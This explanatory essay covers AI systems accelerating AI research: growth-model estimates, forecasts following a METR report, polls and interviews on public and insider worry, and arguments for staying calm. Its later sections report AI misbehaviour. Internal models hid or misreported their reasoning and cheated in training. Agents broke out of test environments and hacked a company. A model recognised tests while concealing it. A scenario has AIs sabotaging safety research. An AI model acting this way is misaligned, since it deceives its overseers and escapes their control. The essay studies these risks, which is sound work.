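They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each doubling of software efficiency has corresponded to about 4.5 more points. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Acceleration would then sustain itself only if 4.5 extra points doubled research effort, or about 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If researchers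 have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated in March, each point has raised their productivity by about 9%.

That is below the threshold, and the true figure may be even lower. Staff probably overestimated their gains, and under Redwood's formula a fourfold gain in labour makes research only about 2.1 times as fast, or roughly 5% per point.

But the average doesn't show the trend. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight of those 16 points, each of the eight would have brought a gain of 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect is growing, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They mention that the share of OpenAI's research computing power used by its internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Davidson, writing two months later and drawing on METR's report,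 also concludes that each step up in ability now adds much more research labour than he had thought. Overall, he thinks an explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

An acceleration might also be real but temporary. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computing that process needs, training would become only twice as efficient. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to computing instead of working hours. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. They describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 for each 1%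 increase in speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

### From AI research to everything else

François Chollet, a software engineer who studies how to measure intelligence, made a more basic objection in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so it can't simply be turned up inside a brain. A brilliant person who grew up alone in a forest would not invent much. He adds that no single human has ever built something more intelligent than a human. Civilization as a whole has been improving its own tools for thousands of years, but science now employs vastly more people than it used to without advancing vastly faster.

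The comparison with civilization is weaker than it looks. Population and technology did accelerate together for most of history, as the shrinking doubling times show. Also, a scientific discovery doesn't immediately produce more scientists, whereas more efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. AI research also needs only a fairly small environment. An AI company already supplies the code, chips and tests, and the feedback loop requires only that AI be good at working with those.

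Chollet's point is a much stronger objection to the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow abilities, which help improve software, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into the loop. So AI could improve faster and faster at tasks that a program can check, such as coding and much of mathematics, while improving slowly at work for which good data is scarce. They consider this lopsided acceleration more likely in the near term than a general one. However, an AI that excels at AI research might discover something that quickly turns narrow progress into broad progress, such as a way for models to learn from far less data.

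Ord describes models based on software efficiency as models of a labour explosion because they predict how many AI researchers there could be but leave open how intelligent those researchers would become. Ord thinks of this as a lower limit, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But even unlimited computing power might not help with tasks where nobody can say what a good answer is.

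### Forecasts after METR's report

*Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes at length an extrapolation by Ajeya Cotra that forms the same kind of series as Solomonoff's. About a year's worth of progress took AI from a modest effect on research to doubling its pace. At the doubled pace, the next year's worth takes six months and doubles the pace again. The doubling after that takes three months, and the next six weeks. If the intervals kept halving forever, they would add up to a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive and expects software to reach a ceiling before infinity, but believes the ceiling is very far away.

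The growth model shows how large r must be for Cotra's year to happen. If software normally triples in efficiency in a year, and the pace doubles with each tripling, then λ − β must be about 0.63. Since λ is at most 1, r must be at least 2.7, near the top of the estimates. If software normally improves tenfold in a year, as a more recent Epoch AI estimate suggests, and the pace doubles with each tenfold gain, r must be at least 1.4, which is unremarkable. Cotra's year is therefore possible, but it requires a favourable reading of the evidence.

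The extrapolation also mixes two sources of acceleration. So far the pace has risen because AI has taken over more of the work, which can't continue once AI does all of it. After that, progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Ord warns that no measurement over a limited period can settle this. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks explosive, but a curve that continued this way would never become infinite.

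The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, reached a similar conclusion to Cotra's using several methods. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather keep than have the world's best human researchers but no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Simple extrapolations of current trends put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

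Their full model gives a median of February 2027, but only after they discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance, so the forecast rests on futures they had recently thought very unlikely. Either one of those futures is happening, or the model has an error that could also affect its predictions of what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error but reached no firm conclusion.

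Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed the question in late November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil put the chance of a software-only explosion over the next three years at 10–20%. Erdil defined this as AI improving itself so much, with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data, that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for a higher figure, and has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo, who put the chance above 50%, thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly once research accelerates.

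Their disagreement is therefore partly about r and partly about Chollet's question of whether success at AI research carries over to everything else. Tadepalli raises the second issue against the AI Futures Project. METR measured how much AI is speeding up AI research, and its results give people who expect AI to stall outside that field no reason to change their minds.

Tadepalli also doubts the speed-up itself. In Redwood's formula, researchers who work seven times as fast are worth as much as eleven times the chips, so Anthropic should rather lose 91% of its computing power for experiments than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power, which implies that they work only about 1.3 times as fast. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI asked about giving up its newest models for the older GPT-5.2,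 not about giving up AI altogether, but the gap between 1.3 and 7 is too wide for that to be the whole explanation. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind recently caught up in public tests, which would be surprising if stronger internal models were already giving its rivals a decisive advantage.

Other forecasters have moved towards Kokotajlo. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, according to Häggström. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he used to think it was most of a decade away and now expects AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the safety researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months. By contrast, experts in a small 2025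 METR survey gave a median chance of 20% that the combined growth of computing power and software efficiency would triple in speed by 2029, and professional forecasters gave 8%.

Most of the people who made these newer forecasts were reacting to the same METR report, from which Anthropic had redacted the most informative evidence, and several used the same few models to interpret it. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would be.

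Cotra's version has the advantage of being testable soon. If it is right, the pace of progress should double again by about May 2027, and once more by August.

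## How worried people are, and what changes their minds

Experts who read the same METR report made very different forecasts, and most of the public has probably never heard of it. Fear of AI therefore may not keep pace with AI research. The actual risk depends on how likely AI is to do harm and how bad the harm would be, and it can change independently of how worried people are. For example, an AI company might increase the risk by quietly doubling the pace of its research, without anyone outside worrying more, and a hit film about rogue AI might make people more worried when the risk hasn't changed.

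### Why some dangers frighten people more than others

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described a study in which different groups ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, put nuclear power first. Experts on risk put it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year, but the lay people's rankings didn't, even though they could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked.

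Slovic and his colleagues also had people rate hazards on a list of qualities, and found that most of the qualities fell into two groups. The first, which they called dread, covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, or put the risk on some people while others get the benefit. The second covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science, or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both, while bicycles scored high on neither. Dread better predicted how risky lay people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

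An accident can also cause alarm far beyond the harm it does if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Slovic's example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody but brought the industry stricter regulation and enormous costs.

As its critics describe it, AI that builds AI has nearly all of these qualities: it could escape human control, it is new, it happens inside companies where the public can't watch, and its worst effects might come years later. Slovic's findings suggest that people who see it this way would fear it strongly even if it had never hurt anyone. But people would fear it little if they pictured programmers using better software, which is what most of the process has looked like so far. Some people expect that familiar picture to last and keep worry low.

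Slovic could compare public fear of nuclear power with death rates, but nobody has a death rate for AI that builds AI. So no figure shows whether the public worries about it too much or too little.

### What Americans tell pollsters

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in late September 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

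Many people also worry about extreme outcomes. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, concludes that 73% believe there is such a risk. That is a fair reading, but the figure doesn't show how large they think the risk is. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably be very concerned.

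YouGov (2026) seems to contradict this result, concluding from a poll in late May that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat. Both could be right, because people can be concerned about a possibility without expecting it. YouGov also surveys volunteers who sign up, while Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers. Roser left polls of volunteers out of a comparison of American surveys because their results can be very biased.

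In all five surveys that Roser compared, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the gap varied a good deal. The Pew Research Center let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Another 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited, a ratio of nearly six to one. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives and 34% said it would do more good, a ratio of about 1.6 to one.

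Fear of AI in general is also much broader than fear of AI research running out of control. When Quinnipiac asked in September which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, so many evidently fear both but fear human misuse more. Quinnipiac also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

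Pollsters seem not to have asked the public directly about AI that builds AI. The closest question comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters. In it, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled, though agree-or-disagree questions tend to produce agreement. Answers in the same poll also depended on the alternatives offered. When the choice was between banning a local data center and allowing it without any AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban, but only 38% did when the alternative was a data center with safeguards.

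### What researchers said in interviews

Pollsters haven't asked the public how worried they are about AI automating AI research, but researchers have been asked. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people, most of them from leading AI companies and universities, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

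The most common reason for worry, raised in 18 interviews, was that automating AI research would make all the other risks worse. One participant said, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Six people worried that whoever automated research first would gain too much power, and six worried that humans would lose their jobs or their relevance.

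Sixteen of the 25 also expressed doubts about explosive growth in the interview. Since 20 called automated research a severe risk, at least 11 did both. So researchers can worry about AI that builds AI without being convinced that it will lead to an intelligence explosion.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement of existing methods. Academics more often thought it would first take a conceptual breakthrough, and most of the participants who had little concern about the risk were academics. All the company researchers said that they regularly discussed the subject at work and that their employers encouraged this. One participant said that anyone who raised it in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

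*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports three explanations that the participants offered for this divide. People who already believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies. Once there, they see progress before outsiders do. The companies also have a reason to exaggerate, because they need to impress investors.

Outsiders should take the company researchers' worry seriously as evidence if it comes from what they have seen, but it shows much less if they already held these views when they applied for the job. Commercial hype could explain bold claims about progress, but it explains private worry less convincingly, because the interviews were anonymous and researchers couldn't use them to impress investors.

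The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed to take part. They found people to invite through searches for papers on recursive self-improvement (RSI), workshops on related subjects, personal contacts, and an AI safety research program. People who find the subject silly would rarely have been invited and would have had little reason to accept. The comparison between companies and universities is weaker still, because it covers only seven current company researchers and nine academics. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

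### Worry inside the companies

According to Field, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies have since signed a public statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace. They included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, which suggests that the concern extends beyond a few dissidents. Because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, though, signing it took little courage at those two companies, so the number of signatures doesn't show how strongly people felt.

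*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from November, describes a concern that goes further than the statement. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

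The employees' main fear was loss of control. More capable models are better at finding ways to cheat during reinforcement learning. Some of the most advanced internal models also hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it, which makes cheating harder to catch. Faster development gives researchers less time to solve the problem before the next model arrives. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads its work on making models behave as intended, quoted a warning that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

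OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests, and that a model isn't safe just because it stays inside the company. Mills doesn't give a number for "many" employees, and people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a journalist than people who aren't. Still, two dozen sources gave a consistent account, which is good evidence that the worry is widespread enough to affect release decisions.

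One trigger seems to have been the kind of warning sign that Slovic described. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said this incident began a broader shift in how the leading companies thought about scaling up safely. Insiders treated it as a sign of what more capable models might do, even though nobody had died.

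Slovic's experts were much less worried about nuclear power than the public was, but many of the people closest to AI are among the most worried about it. Another insider, quoted in a separate Fortune (2026) article, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That is one person's impression, and no survey of staff by rank supports it.

### Why some people expect powerful AI soon and stay calm

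Ten years ago, people who weren't worried about AI often said that human-level AI was a century away. Many now expect it within a few years and still aren't worried. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) suggests that they expect AI to take a long time to transform the world once it arrives (a slow takeoff, or none at all).

Takeoff speed usually means the time from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, but people disagree about what counts as either. Cotra therefore proposes measuring it by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. For example, if AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields in 2028, takeoff speed would be the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that each calendar year would then bring.

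People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would improve itself for some months, after which technologies that would have taken humans centuries would arrive within months, weeks or even days. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI would also have to automate factories and other physical work before progress could speed itself up, but that the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger instead think AI might speed up research modestly, or just stop it from slowing down.

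People who agree on when AI will speed up progress can still reasonably differ greatly in how worried they are, because they may expect speed-ups of different sizes. If AI made physical technology advance 1.5 times as fast, ten years of progress would take nearly seven years, and governments could respond much as they do now. If it made progress 100 times as fast, the same progress would take about five weeks.

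Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean something less capable than others do. They would therefore expect a longer gap between AGI and AI far beyond human ability.

Cotra suspects this but has no survey to support it. The suspicion fits the debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who disagree about how likely a rapid explosion is and how soon AI could take over all human work. It also fits the view of one company researcher in the interviews, who rejected the idea that self-improvement would suddenly start working one day and described the change as "much more gradual".

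The interviews also suggest that the speed people expect doesn't fully explain how worried they are. Field found that believing in RSI was separate from expecting it to turn out well. Some optimists accepted that AI might take over the entire research process, but thought that humans could still set its goals and enjoy faster science and better medicine. They are calm because they expect humans to stay in control, so evidence of a faster takeoff might not change their minds. At least 11 researchers doubted there would be an explosion but still called automated research a severe risk.

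Cotra's explanation also applies mainly to people who follow the debate about AI risk. Much of the public worries about harms that don't require a takeoff, such as criminals using today's models.

### Whether news of acceleration changes minds

If learning that AI speeds up AI research made people more worried, public concern might have risen as AI took over more of that research. The Pew Research Center has the longest series of comparable survey answers, having repeatedly asked Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel.

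| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known, and then stayed level for three years. During those years, AI went from occasionally helping programmers to writing most of the code at Anthropic. Either the public didn't notice this change or it didn't affect how concerned they were on balance.

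The answers don't rule out a change in how strongly people felt, because someone who went from mildly worried to terrified would answer the same way both times. And Pew asked the question in June 2026, before the break-outs became news.

Other surveys show mixed trends. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026. Quinnipiac put the share at 53% in September, after the summer's incidents. Yet YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) described rising concern that same month. The incidents may have made people more afraid of AI in general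 without changing what they expected from the chatbots they use.

Even where concern rose, the use of AI in AI research may have had little to do with it. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports that more Americans were worried in October about AI moving too fast. But young adults also became more concerned about its effects on the environment and education, and neither concern depends on AI being used to build AI. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. People could get that impression from new chatbots or a new data center nearby, without knowing how companies make their models.

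Comparing informed people with uninformed people doesn't show whether learning about AI makes people worry, either. In a report by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, people who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge were more likely to think the risks were a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. But the test covered whether AI can deceive humans and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. People who knew these alarming facts scored higher, so some connection between scores and worry was almost certain. People who were already worried may also have read more about AI.

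In a summer 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 63% of heavy AI users said there was too little regulation of AI, compared with 71% of people who didn't use it. Using AI may make people less worried about it, or people who are less worried may be more willing to use it.

Among insiders, the timing of warnings fits a little better with the idea that AI building AI makes people worry. *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (Axios, February 2026) reported that a round of warnings had followed evidence of models helping to build themselves. OpenAI's latest model had helped with its own training, and Anthropic's Cowork tool had been used to build itself. But OpenAI had also just broken up a team responsible for making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, and AI was threatening jobs in software and law. Any of these could have prompted people to speak out. METR's November report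 later led several forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner, but people can expect it sooner without fearing it more, and these forecasters already worked on the subject for a living.

An experiment could separate these causes, but none of these polls included one. Researchers could tell a random half of a large sample that AI had roughly doubled one company's pace of progress, tell the other half nothing, and ask everyone the same questions about risk. If about half the people told nothing were worried, researchers would need around 1,600 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a five-point difference. Slovic's work suggests that the wording would matter too, so a careful experiment would describe the same fact in two ways, as programmers getting more done with better tools and as AI systems building their own successors.

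## The argument that AI-built AI would make people less worried

People who expect the public to stay calm about AI-built AI are betting on the duller of those two descriptions, in which programmers simply get better tools. No single author seems to have made the whole case. Its parts come from people who disagree about much else, some of whom worry a great deal about AI. Together they make four claims:

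1. Progress will be gradual enough for people to notice problems and fix them.
2. AI-built AI is ordinary engineering by many people with many tools, and no single machine rewrites itself.
3. The AI labour that speeds up AI research can also do safety research.
4. AIs may refuse to build successors whose goals they can't control.

Each claim might make people feel calmer without giving them a good reason to be, or the reverse.

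### Gradual change and early warnings

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expected somebody to build slightly weaker AI before anybody builds the most powerful kind, and expected the weaker AI to have already transformed the world by then. If he is right, people should meet milder forms of each danger first.

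In *Why AI risk might be solved*, Rohin Shah summarises interviews that the research group AI Impacts held with four fairly optimistic people, including Christiano and Shah. Shah's main reason for optimism was that researchers would see problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants to build AI that works against its makers. Shah estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra effort from people who focus on the long-term future.

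That figure depends heavily on AI improving gradually. Shah put the chance of catastrophe at 70% if AI's abilities jumped suddenly, though with far less confidence. These estimates imply that Shah thought a sudden jump was at most about 14% likely, since 70% of 14% is already about 10%, the whole risk. Someone who shared Shah's other views but thought a sudden jump was as likely as not should put the risk at 35% or more.

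A "gradual" takeoff can also leave less time than the word suggests. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, a continuous slope that nobody would want to ski down. In the model it discusses, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Clearly superhuman AI follows within another year.

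The term "slow takeoff" may reassure people more than the forecast it describes should. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a forum post, urges researchers to drop the term because listeners will predictably think it means they have more time.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and predicted that living through the singularity would be "impressive but manageable". He wrote that people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, then soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel, and that exponential progress always looks vertical when people look ahead and flat when they look back.

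This argument explains well why people might stay calm, but it doesn't show that they should. If AI's abilities double every year, the coming year always adds as much as all the years before it, and last year's models always look half as good. People would see this both at the harmless start of the curve and just before something dangerous, so they can't judge from how it feels which point they have reached. Altman doesn't treat that feeling as proof of safety either, and lists solving the alignment problem, meaning getting AI to pursue what people really want, as the first step.

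Gradual progress can also make researchers less careful. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares a sudden takeoff to switching on a particle collider or setting off the first atomic bomb, where everyone can see when to stop and check. If capabilities grow slowly, researchers may take each step without weighing the risk again. However, the same post also says that a slow takeoff lets people experiment on weaker AIs before any of them could cause a catastrophe, which is Shah's point.

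After many steps without disaster, people may feel that they have tested for danger and found none. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* uses the example of weapons deliveries to Ukraine to show that such a record proves little. The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose that two theories seem equally likely at first. In one, each new generation of models has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and in the other it has no chance. After three generations without a catastrophe, the first theory is still 48.5% likely. After thirty it is still 35% likely, and if it were true, the chance of at least one catastrophe in those thirty generations would have been about 45%.

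Shah expects small failures that people can study, so the argument rests on more than the absence of disaster. But companies may stop a failure from showing without fixing its cause. Shah named this as the likely point of disagreement with pessimists, and didn't know why the two sides' intuitions about it differed so much.

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) reports test results that show how a superficial repair could go unnoticed. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in only about 1% of transcripts, but measurements of its internal activity suggested that it had recognised the test in 29%. When Anthropic suppressed this activity, misbehaviour rose modestly. A company that kept training its models until they passed every test might therefore end up with models that are good at recognising tests.

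Optimists can reply that people accept crude repairs when a fault does little harm. Companies release chatbots with known biases because the chatbots are useful anyway, but optimists would expect them to respond very differently to strong evidence that a model might kill people on a huge scale. Companies would plausibly have the motive to act, since their own staff would be among the victims, but that motive doesn't help if a crude repair has also removed the evidence.

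### Ordinary engineering by many people

In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay on the site AI Prospects, Eric Drexler describes self-improving AI as thousands of specialised tools that each make research a little easier and that people combine. Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, calls the common idea of a machine that rewrites its own code in isolation a legacy view.

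One of Drexler's examples is older than today's chatbots. To train a neural network, a program has to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Researchers once derived the formulas for this by hand for each new family of models, which was slow and led to mistakes. Then programs such as Theano derived them automatically, and many more people could build neural networks. Nobody found this sinister, though the automation sped up AI research. Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is.

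Drexler's account gives people some reason to worry less about a single machine with a will of its own, but no reason to expect slow progress. Drexler writes that removing one bottleneck brings a small gain but removing all of them would mean a revolution, and expects networks of such tools to lead to superintelligence.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and expect the effects to be ordinary as well. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were nothing like a separate species. One of their main reasons is that people take a long time to change how they work. In an example quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users had been using its reasoning models on a given day. At that time, Narayanan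 and Kapoor also said that recursive self-improvement (RSI) would be no exception to these patterns.

Narayanan (July 2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement (RSI). Narayanan still thought that nothing a company achieved in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

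In a later note on Anthropic's figures, Narayanan explains why a company that delegates most of its research to AI might still not see an explosion. A year earlier, people had expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers and ship software moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. Narayanan expects the same in research because even when AI can do every task that people can specify, people will still have to do the work between those tasks, which is hard to write down. Researchers who all consult similar models may also end up with similar ideas, so each could produce more without the field advancing faster.

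Narayanan sees the human bottleneck as good news. More capable models need not be less safe, in this view, as long as people are involved at enough points in the process and companies invest in understanding and controlling AI. This is a good reason to worry less, but only while the bottleneck lasts.

The journalist Kelsey Piper points out in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) that OpenAI is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic are handing as much research as they can to AI. People would then read reports that AIs had written about experiments that other AIs had designed and run. Each new internal model would speed up the work, until the next report arrived before anyone had finished the last one, so human oversight would shrink even if nothing went wrong.

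Lermen estimates that ten thousand agents, each producing a thousand tokens a second, would write almost a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time at 250 words a minute would read roughly 86 million words a day, or about one ten-thousandth of the output. If computing power kept growing at the rate Lermen assumes, the share they could read would fall to less than a millionth by 2030.

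Nobody would need to read all of the trillion tokens, just as the head of a laboratory doesn't follow every thought of the staff. Most of the text would be routine, and people could read summaries and check samples. The main question is whether they could trust the AI that wrote the summaries, and the misleading reports in Epoch AI's experiment are a reason to doubt it. Lermen adds that people stop double-checking an automated process once its first results have held up. Psychologists have documented this pattern in other kinds of automation, and if it holds here, people would worry less simply because they had stopped checking.

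Companies have a selfish reason to keep people involved. Poor oversight can slow a company down as well as endanger others, as OpenAI's two-week pause in training showed. But that reason weakens as the agents become, or appear to become, more reliable.

Piper and Narayanan disagree less than their headlines suggest. Piper grants that people would have plenty of time to adapt if each year brought one somewhat better model. Narayanan thinks that full RSI could break the balance that keeps people in control, and that it would be better to regulate closed loops without people than to limit computing power. Anthropic also says that full RSI might raise the risk of losing control of AI. They all place the danger at the point where people are no longer in the loop, so the argument from ordinary engineering isn't a reason to worry less about what happens after that.

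It probably does explain much of the calm people feel now. Piper is convinced that the public doesn't know about the plan and would otherwise try to stop it. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical 2026 essay, suggests that people like the idea that AI is normal technology mainly because they want it to be true, and its author admits to wanting this too.

A few people who are trying to make AI build itself are calm about it. One is Richard Socher, who runs Recursive, a $4.65 billion startup with that aim. In *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Socher dismisses frightening forecasts as "very creative sci-fi scenarios" and gives capitalism as one of three reasons there will be no apocalypse. Socher knows the technology well, but he also has a financial interest in other people staying calm.

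### Safety research done by AI

The most direct reason to worry less is that AI able to do research can also work on making AI safe. Claude agents have already beaten two human researchers on a question about how a weak model can supervise a strong one. According to a comment on Redwood Research's blog, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, thinks AI has made the junior researchers he supervises far faster.

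Shah also argues that AI systems perhaps ten times as intelligent as people would probably still think in concepts that people can understand, which would make them easier to supervise. People could then leave those systems to supervise the next, stranger generation. Christiano, too, only asks that people leave their AI successors at least as well placed as people are today, since the successors will be better informed and more intelligent. On this view, people today have to get one step right and pass on a problem no worse than the one they started with, without having to work out how to control a vastly superhuman machine.

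Lermen's main objection is that AI will speed up capability research more than safety research. Programs can check code and mathematics, but nobody has a comparable score for whether a model is honest or would let people correct it. Some open questions are also conceptual, such as what a model should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

A simple calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose that at the old human pace, dangerous AI is K years away and the safety work it calls for takes S years. If AI makes capability research c times as fast and safety research s times as fast, the safety work is ready in time only if

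S/s < K/c.

If K is 10 and S is 6, people working without AI would finish the safety work four years before the danger arrives. If AI then makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast, the danger arrives after one year and the safety work takes two. Safety researchers would be getting three times as much done as before, and might well feel optimistic, even though the situation had gone from safe to unsafe. If AI made both ten times as fast, the safety work would still finish first, but with less than five months to spare instead of four years.

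The outcome depends partly on companies, which decide what their agents work on. They could give safety research far more of their chips, or hold back capability research until safety research caught up. Some safety work also has good measures. The experiment on supervising strong models had a score, and researchers have built benchmarks for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. So s could exceed c in some areas. But the gains would come first in work that has a score, and Lermen argues that the hardest parts of safety research don't have one.

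Checking the work is also difficult, because a person who asks an untrustworthy model to study whether models are trustworthy can't simply accept the answer. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ryan Greenblatt describes a future in which AIs sabotage the experiments meant to test them, diseases get cured, and everyone celebrates that AI turned out well. In that case, automated safety research would reassure people even though the sabotage of that research should worry them.

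Shah's plan avoids this only if people can check the first step themselves. The plan is more reassuring while models still write out their reasoning in ordinary language, but Lermen warns that automated researchers looking for efficiency might replace that language with something people can't read.

### AIs that refuse to build their successors

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Peter Salib argues that many AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because a more capable successor could threaten the AI that built it in the same way that a more capable AI threatens people. Writers on AI risk often assume that such AIs would improve themselves, since greater ability helps with almost any goal.

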